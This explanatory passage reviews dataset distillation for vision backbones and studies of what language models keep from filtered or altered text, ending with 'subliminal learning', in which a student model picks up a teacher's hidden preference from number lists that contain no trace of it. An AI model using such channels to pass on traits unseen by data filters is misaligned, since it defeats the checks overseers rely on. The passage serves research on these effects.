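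A small example shows how both facts can hold. Suppose there are two breeds and two backgrounds, and a backbone describes each image with two numbers, $(a s,\,b t)$. Here $s=\pm1$ is the breed, $t=\pm1$ is the background, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths with which the backbone encodes them. In the training data $s$ always equals $t$, so the class averages are $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, and a linear classifier learns weights proportional to $(a,b)$. Its score for a new image is proportional to

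$$a^2 s+b^2 t$$

When breed and background disagree, the larger of $a$ and $b$ determines the classifier's answer. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the classifier follows the background every time, although the first number identifies the breed perfectly.

The distilled images and the full-data probe depend on the same class averages here, so there is good reason to expect them to agree. But the images will mostly show whatever the backbone encodes most strongly, and this can hide weaker signals that the network also computes, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

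### Do the images add anything to testing?

One ordinary photograph per class is enough to show the gap between the two backbones, so the distilled images probably don't reveal anything hidden by showing it.

In *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the exact ridge-regression solution for the linear probe and adjusted the distilled images until that probe classified real photographs well. The resulting images are dense, unreadable textures that do not resemble natural pictures.

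| Training images for Spawrious | DINO-v2 | MoCo-v3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 78.1% | 35.8% | 42 |
| One random photograph per class | 68.1% | 31.8% | 36 |
| The photograph nearest each class's average features | 80.2% | 30.5% | 50 |
| Linear gradient matching, one image per class | 80.8% | 32.7% | 48 |
| Peng and colleagues' method, one image per class | 78.3% | 33.2% | 45 |

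A simple accuracy test already finds the weakness that the pictures of dogs and backgrounds illustrate. The pictures might still save time by suggesting which cue to test, since a low score alone does not show the cause. However, Spawrious was built around backgrounds, so the researchers already knew to check them. They also discuss the images from only the best and worst backbones. CLIP and EVA-02 both scored about 50% with the full data, and it would be useful to know whether their images look halfway between those of the other two. A fairer test would show people the distilled images from several new backbones, without the scores, and ask them to predict which backbones would fail.

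Distillation could also have added some of the backgrounds. Cui, Wang and colleagues found in *Ameliorate Spurious Correlations in Dataset Condensation* that distillation amplifies background cues as well as colours. This cannot explain why DINO-v2's images kept the dogs, since the distillation method was the same. But it means that the share of a distilled image filled by background may not be a reliable measure of how heavily a probe trained on the full data relies on backgrounds.

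Using a single distilled image per class can hide differences between backbones, as it did on Waterbirds, a similar dataset with land birds and water birds. Probes trained on the full data scored from 74.3% with MoCo-v3 to 95.5% with DINO-v2, while those trained on distilled images scored from 77.8% to 82.1%. Land birds make up 4,510 of the 5,794 test images, so a classifier that called every bird a land bird would score 77.8%, the same as the distilled-image probe for MoCo-v3. CLIP and EVA-02 scored 77.9% and 78.0%. These three probes may have learned little more than to call every bird a land bird. Measuring accuracy separately for land birds and water birds would show whether they did.

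### Transfer between backbones

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann also used distilled images to compare backbones. They distilled ImageNet-1k with one backbone, then used a different backbone to assign each test photograph to the class of its nearest distilled image. They compared the accuracy with mutual nearest neighbours, a measure of how similarly the two backbones arrange photographs. A photograph scores 0.4 if four of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both backbones, and the measure averages these scores over many photographs.

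| Backbones A and B | Shared neighbours | Normalised accuracy, images from A used with B | Normalised accuracy, images from B used with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-v2 and EVA-02 | 0.39 | 95.5 | 86.1 |
| DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 | 0.30 | 70.2 | 76.8 |
| CLIP and EVA-02 | 0.26 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| CLIP and DINO-v2 | 0.21 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| CLIP and MoCo-v3 | 0.18 | 46.6 | 57.2 |

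Distilled images transfer better between more similar backbones, with a correlation of about 0.83 across the 12 results. But these results come from only four backbones, which give six similarity values. CLIP is in all three of the least similar pairs, so something specific to CLIP could explain part of the pattern.

Transfer also depends on direction. Images distilled using DINO-v2 worked better with each of the other backbones than that backbone's images worked with DINO-v2. Similarity cannot explain this difference, because the similarity measure is the same in both directions. DINO-v2 also gives the highest accuracy on the full dataset, and the researchers suggest that a better backbone produces images that transfer better.

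The distillation method also has a large effect on transfer. On ImageNet-100, a MoCo-v3 probe trained on images distilled from CLIP with linear gradient matching reached 41.8% accuracy when the algorithm made one altered copy of each image per step, and 61.6% when it made ten. With Xia and colleagues' class averages and ten copies, it reached 72.0%. The backbones were the same each time, so their similarity can't explain these differences. A probe trained on real photographs chosen with CLIP reached 74.7%. MoCo-v3 can therefore use photographs that are typical in CLIP's representation, and the poor transfer comes largely from patterns that the optimiser put into the synthetic images.

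Peng and colleagues' images transferred much worse, with 46% to 57% accuracy on other backbones, compared with 62% to 87% for linear gradient matching. Still, CLIP and MoCo-v3 were the worst pair in both directions with all three methods. Similarity between backbones therefore seems to influence which pairs transfer best, but the overall level of accuracy depends largely on the method.

### Drifting towards the whole class

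Linear gradient matching has to optimise all the classes together, which takes so much memory that it was limited to one image per class. The drifting method, which Cazenavette and colleagues published in November 2026, works on one class at a time and needs no classifier.

Let $u$ be the features of one altered copy of a synthetic image. The method computes a shift for $u$ from the features $v$ of the real images in the class and the features $u'$ of all the other synthetic copies:

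$$V(u)=\frac{\sum_{v}\kappa(u,v)\,(v-u)}{\sum_{v}\kappa(u,v)}-\frac{\sum_{u'}\kappa(u,u')\,(u'-u)}{\sum_{u'}\kappa(u,u')},\qquad \kappa(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|/\tau}$$

The two terms are the pull and push described earlier, and the weight $\kappa$ makes nearby images count more. With $\tau=0.5$, an image at a distance of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one at a distance of 3. The algorithm treats $u+V(u)$ as a fixed target, adjusts the pixels to bring $u$ closer to it, and then computes a new target. Copies of the same image also repel one another, so different crops of one image come to resemble different photographs.

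Drifted images are therefore better suited to showing what a backbone's features preserve about a class, while linear gradient matching is better suited to showing what a probe might use to tell classes apart. For example, if every animal in a dataset stood on grass, grass would not separate the classes, so linear gradient matching would be unlikely to include it. Drifting would include it because the photographs contain it.

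Cazenavette and colleagues distilled ImageNet-1k with seven backbones: a ResNet-18, a vision transformer trained with labels, CLIP, SigLIP2, EVA-02, MoCo-v3 and DINOv3. Like CLIP, the newer SigLIP2 learned from pictures and text. Each backbone produced ten images for the monarch butterfly in its own style. CLIP's images were murky, with poorly defined backgrounds. The researchers suggest this may come from CLIP's close ties to text or from its training objective, which SigLIP2 does not share.

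### Coverage

To measure how well a distilled set represents a class, Cazenavette and colleagues used a score called coverage. For each real test image $y_j$, they found the distance $r_j$ to its fifth-nearest real neighbour. The image counts as covered if at least one distilled image $x_i$ lies within that distance:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\min_i\,d(x_i,y_j)\le r_j\big]$$

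Here $M$ is the number of test images in the class and $d$ is a distance between features. The comparison included each distilled image and ten random crops of it, so ten images per class gave 110 points to cover 50 test images.

The score depends on which backbone's features are used to compute the distances. In the table, each row is a set of ten images per class made from random noise, and each column is the backbone used to score them. Scores are in brackets where the same backbone was also used to make the images.

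| Backbone that made the images | CLIP | SigLIP2 | MoCo-v3 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | (77.2%) | 50.4% | 20.4% | 28.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 84.7% | (78.0%) | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | 72.2% | 61.2% | (91.9%) | 48.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.1% | 77.0% | 83.4% | (95.1%) |

Images distilled using MoCo-v3 appear to cover the classes better than those distilled using DINOv3 when measured with MoCo-v3's features, by 91.9% to 83.4%. When measured with SigLIP2's features, DINOv3's images are ahead by 77.0% to 61.2%. The optimiser had worked directly on MoCo-v3's features when making the first set, so Cazenavette and colleagues leave out of their rankings any score measured with the model used to distil the images.

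In the CLIP column, CLIP's images cover less of the real classes than SigLIP2's or DINOv3's, even though scoring with CLIP's own features should favour CLIP's images. If the butterflies were murky because of how CLIP represents photographs, its images should have matched real photographs best in those features. It seems more likely that good images are hard to produce by optimising through CLIP. The murkiness would then reflect how CLIP's features respond to changes in pixels, and would be little evidence of which parts of a photograph they preserve.

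### How the settings shape the pictures

Both methods use three techniques that make the images more natural and easier to use with other backbones. Each technique also changes what a person sees in the images.

The first is an image pyramid. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the algorithm stores each image as layers $P_r$ of $1\times1$, $2\times2$, $4\times4$ and so on up to $256\times256$ pixels, enlarges them all to full size and adds them:

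$$x=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{r}\operatorname{enlarge}(P_r)\Big)$$

The sigmoid function keeps pixel values within their normal range. Optimisation starts with the coarsest layers and adds a finer one every 200 steps. Changing the coarsest layer alters all 65,536 pixels at once, so large smooth shapes appear first and fine patterns come later. Without this pyramid of layers, fine repetitive patterns fill the images.

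The second technique is a fixed correction that shifts the images towards natural combinations of red, green and blue. Without it, a distilled pineapple was oversaturated and partly blue. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann added the correction to keep the backbone's colour biases out of the images. That makes sense for training data, but anyone studying the backbone might want to see those biases.

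Third, the algorithm randomly crops, flips and adds noise to the images at every step. Cropping favours images that repeat their main content in several places and sizes, because these remain useful after being cropped. Several butterflies in one picture may therefore reflect the cropping more than the backbone. Without the cropping, flipping and noise, the images were blobs of colour with little structure.

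Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann removed one technique at a time when distilling ImageNet-100. The figures are averages over the four backbones.

| Version | Probe on the same backbone | Probe on the other backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| No colour correction | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| No pyramid | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| No crops, flips or noise | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Dropping the pyramid changes the images drastically but lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points on the backbone that made them. Shapes and fine patterns are almost equally good training data for that backbone, so the pyramid determines which of them appears. Cazenavette and colleagues found the same with drifting and DINOv3. Replacing the pyramid with plain pixels cut coverage, measured with SigLIP2, from 77.0% to 41.9%, but the accuracy of a SigLIP2 probe fell only from 77.5% to 77.2%.

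Peng and colleagues' textures lead to the same conclusion. A DINO-v2 probe trained on one texture per class reached 75.6% on ImageNet-1k, slightly more than with the recognisable images from linear gradient matching. Two sets of images can therefore look nothing alike and still train a probe on the same backbone about equally well. Comparing backbones under identical settings, as both of Cazenavette's papers do, is still informative because the settings cannot cause the differences on their own. But a difference that appears under only one group of settings is weak evidence about the backbones. Repeating the comparison without the colour correction, or with different crops, would show which differences persist.

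### Testing a reading by intervention

Matching a distilled image to an accuracy score, as in the Spawrious case, shows only that the two are associated. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks association below intervention as evidence of cause. Three interventions would test the claim that a MoCo-v3 probe relies on backgrounds because backgrounds dominate the backbone's features.

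An experimenter could change the test photographs by cutting out each dog and pasting it onto each of the four training backgrounds, then count how often the full-data probe changes its answer. Pasting the dog onto another picture of its original kind of background would control for flaws introduced by the cutting and pasting, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Swapping the dogs while keeping the backgrounds would similarly measure how much the probe relies on the breed.

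Another experiment would find the directions in MoCo-v3's features that encode the background, using photographs in which breed and background vary independently, then remove those directions from every image's features and train a new probe on Spawrious. If the features encode breed more weakly than background, accuracy should rise well above 35.8%. If accuracy stayed near 35.8%, the features would probably not separate these breeds well enough, and the backgrounds in the distilled images would be a poor explanation of the low score.

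The last experiment would change the distilled images themselves. DINO-v2's images show dogs, but the probe might learn mainly from fine patterns that people don't notice, as Ilyas and colleagues' networks did. The experimenter could blur the visible dog in each image, train a new probe, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from blurring an equal area of background. Blurring the dog would also destroy any fine patterns inside its outline, so a second version should keep the outline and replace only those patterns.

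## What do language models keep from filtered or altered text?

A language model is a network that predicts missing or upcoming words in text. Researchers can remove one kind of sentence, topic or information from its training text, retrain, and test whether the new model learns it anyway. Grammar often survives, because models can partly learn a rare construction from related ones. Specific facts seem easier to keep out. A model can also pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them.

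Dataset distillation is harder to apply to text than to images, because an optimiser can change a pixel's brightness gradually but can't gradually turn the word "cat" into "dog". It can instead adjust the vectors that represent words inside a network. The 2019 paper *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* did this for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and training on 20 synthetic "sentences" gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full dataset. But these sentences are sequences of vectors that need not match real words, so people can't read them, and they work only with networks that use the same word vectors. Classifying reviews is also a much narrower task than learning a language. Most evidence about what language models keep therefore comes from filtering or altering ordinary text.

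### Training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model needs word order. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and English Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. This preserves which words occur together but removes most of the information about their order. For other versions, they shuffled chunks of up to four words, or replaced the whole text with words drawn at random according to their frequency.

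They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) using sentences in normal order. One task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Another, PAWS, is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, by checking whether each one preferred the correct verb form in sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here". Guessing would score 50%.

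| Text used for pre-training | MNLI | PAWS | Verb forms, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled in chunks of up to four words | 83.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| None (random weights) | 65.7% | 56.6% | not tested |

Across tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the text word by word lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points, while using random words lowered them by 18. Most of the benefit of pre-training for these tasks therefore came from learning which words occur together.

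The models could still have learned word order during fine-tuning, so Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well. Accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks, which evidently depend little on word order, but it fell noticeably on the others, including PAWS. The shuffled model's 89.7% on PAWS thus depends partly on what it learned during fine-tuning. Its score on verb forms, which was not far above guessing, is better evidence of what it learned from shuffled text.

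Sinha and colleagues' probes for grammatical structure gave more favorable results for the model trained on shuffled text. On one set of sentences, the probe reached 80.4% accuracy with the normal model and 69.3% with the shuffled one. But it reached 74.2% with a model trained on random words, whose training data contained no real sentences. The probe must therefore have learned much of the grammar from its own training.

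### How word order survived the shuffling

Shuffling removed less information than it seemed to. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller pieces the model processes. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from this that neighbouring positions are related.

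Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. In a plain random shuffle of $N$ words, each pair of neighbouring words stays together in the right order with probability $1/N$, which is 20% for a five-word sentence and about 3% for a thirty-word one.

A third clue comes from sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so the words in a sentence partly indicate where it ends. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small models trained on randomly drawn words. When all sentences used the same word frequencies, the vectors the models use to represent positions showed no pattern. When short and long sentences used different word frequencies, a pattern appeared, even though the words within each sentence were in random order.

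They also gave the full-size models normal sentences and trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was 71.8% accurate on the shuffled model, 80.4% on the normal one and 50.2% on a model without position vectors. They took this as evidence that the shuffled model contains information about natural word order. However, the position vectors encode where each word is in the test sentence, so the probe may only show that this information reaches the last layer. An untrained model with position vectors would be a useful control.

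Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tasks. On two of them, shuffled pre-training lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points, but on a larger group that depends more on context it lowered them by 8.1 points, even after fine-tuning on normal sentences. One of these tasks is working out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A model can't do this reliably without knowing who explained the theory to whom. The small losses that Sinha and colleagues found were thus partly due to the tasks they chose.

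### Learning a construction from related ones

In 2024, Patil and colleagues used a more selective method than shuffling, which they called filtered-corpus training. For each of 15 grammatical constructions, they removed every example from English Wikipedia and trained a new model on the remaining text. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "the boys who met Anna hurt themselves" and "the boys who met Anna hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Removing the relevant sentences generally had only a modest effect, so the models must have learned much of the grammar from other sentences.

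Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied where language models' knowledge of rare constructions comes from. They chose the construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It appeared 2,448 times in their 100-million-word corpus, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They replaced all of these utterances with other text to keep the corpus the same size.

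Misra and Mahowald tested the models on about 2,000 new examples. A model got an example right if it scored the correct phrase above all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Accuracy was about 70% for models trained on the full corpus and 47% for those trained without the construction. They give the chance level as 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But if the five phrases were scored at random, the correct one would rank first 20% of the time, so 20% is a fairer baseline, and 47% is still well above it.

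A few examples may have escaped the filter. To test whether this mattered, the researchers put 300 of the original phrases into an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days", and left the rest unchanged. This hardly changed the results, so a few missed examples probably can't explain the 47%.

Misra and Mahowald then removed other phrases along with the construction. Models trained without phrases that treat a plural measurement as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", gave the unseen construction a substantially lower score. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had less effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing construction, made almost no difference.

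In the original corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers removed text until the two were equally common after "a" or "an", the score also fell substantially. The models had therefore learned the construction partly from similar grammar and partly from how often each kind of word follows "a" or "an".

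### Searching for the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched for them automatically, using influence functions to estimate how much each sentence in the Wikipedia corpus supported a model's grammatical preferences for the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. For each phenomenon, the study excluded the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

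They then removed these 60,000 sentences and retrained. Accuracy on new test pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon and all five starting models, with a median extra drop of about 12 points. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

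The influential sentences shared little more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they were typically 4.7 times as likely to share part of the phenomenon's grammatical structure. This supports Misra and Mahowald's account that models learn a rare construction from related ones.

However, Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the corpus when they retrained. Their experiment therefore shows that indirect evidence helps a model that also has direct evidence, but not that a model relies on indirect evidence when direct evidence is missing. Removing both kinds of evidence would test that. Also, the filters for three of the phenomena catch a construction only when it contains particular words, so some of the "indirect" sentences may contain the same construction with other words.

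Models do not always generalise in this way. Dai and colleagues list several studies in which models failed to do so or did so weakly, including *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024).

### Removing a topic

If models can reconstruct grammar, they might also reconstruct facts deliberately removed from their training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology knowledge that could be misused. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered text. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase of more specialised text. A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed 5.0% of that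 phase.

Four-option multiple-choice questions measured the unwanted knowledge. One format gave the model all four options together, and the other had it score each answer separately. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Filter | Options shown together | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
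| Keywords, with a classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models scored each answer separately, filtering reduced their accuracy to about chance. They did better than chance when the options appeared together, but clues in the options may explain this. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

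A low score could also mean that the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, which should not teach the missing facts. Models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after ordinary training quickly recovered it, while the filtered models did not improve. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the missing facts. They also learned much less than other protected models from 10,000 steps of training on the removed kind of text, although further training would presumably teach them the facts eventually.

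The filtered models still did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts, but not the ability to read and reason about the subject.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more precisely, dropping individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. They removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. They estimated that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text equally well, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Their models covered only about a hundredfold range of computation, so the 1/7,000 figure must rely on extrapolation. Both kinds of filtering became more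 effective as the models grew.

Facts removed from training text probably stay absent more easily than grammar does, because the remaining text rarely determines them. A model can work out the grammar of "a beautiful five days" from thousands of similar phrases, but it can't work out a particular compound's melting point that way. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. In earlier studies, filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

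Whether filtering works also seems to depend on how developers do it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, and notes that developers often don't report how much they removed. It lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from the harmless text that remains.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

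Filtering out text about a subject doesn't always stop a model from learning about it from other text. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. A person checking the data would find nothing relevant, as with the invisible patterns in relabelled photographs.

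This worked reliably when teacher and student started from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If they start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any material moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's.

The simplest case takes two lines. Suppose learning the preference changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on the lists of numbers then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

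$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's weights can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its preference through a gradient step, the student's step also tends to strengthen that preference. But the theorem doesn't establish by how much, and it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible between models with different starting weights. A list of numbers also gives the student much less information than the teacher's full outputs.

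### Is a shared starting point necessary?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. For example, 2.0% of Qwen's answers named cats before training, and 1.2% did after training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats. However, training on numbers might itself make a model name cats less often, so a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher would be a better comparison than Qwen before training.

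In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made that comparison with several small models and found transfer between models with different starting weights. They counted the successful runs, in which the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student of a neutral teacher was. The right-hand column covers only these runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in probability |
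|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would produce far fewer successes than this, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. Sharing one does make a large difference for these models, most of which belong to the Pythia family. In the OLMo family, models that shared starting weights but not training text showed no more transfer than models that shared neither. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

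In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the network's weights. This casts doubt on another proposed requirement, the use of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA.

### What carries the preference?

Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the numbers were enough to pass on a preference. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the preference was therefore in a very simple statistic, which a filter for animal names would miss.

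In OLMo models, the artificial lists kept only 5% to 36% of the effect. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order mattered more there. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network, in which a preference changes the numbers in arbitrary ways that only a very similar network can decode. That account fits the larger models better than Pythia. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

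Soft labels pass on preferences more consistently. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They removed text that mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still included the animal's name as a possible next word. Students with a different starting point from the teacher's picked up the preference about as well as students with the same one. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left out animal names. Qin and colleagues' image classifiers similarly learned about a missing class from the labels on other photographs.

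A student may also learn something broader than the teacher's exact preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students became more likely to name related traits, sometimes more so than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments use teachers that like something, so a student that names owls may prefer them or may only tend to mention them. A teacher that dislikes owls would help distinguish these possibilities.
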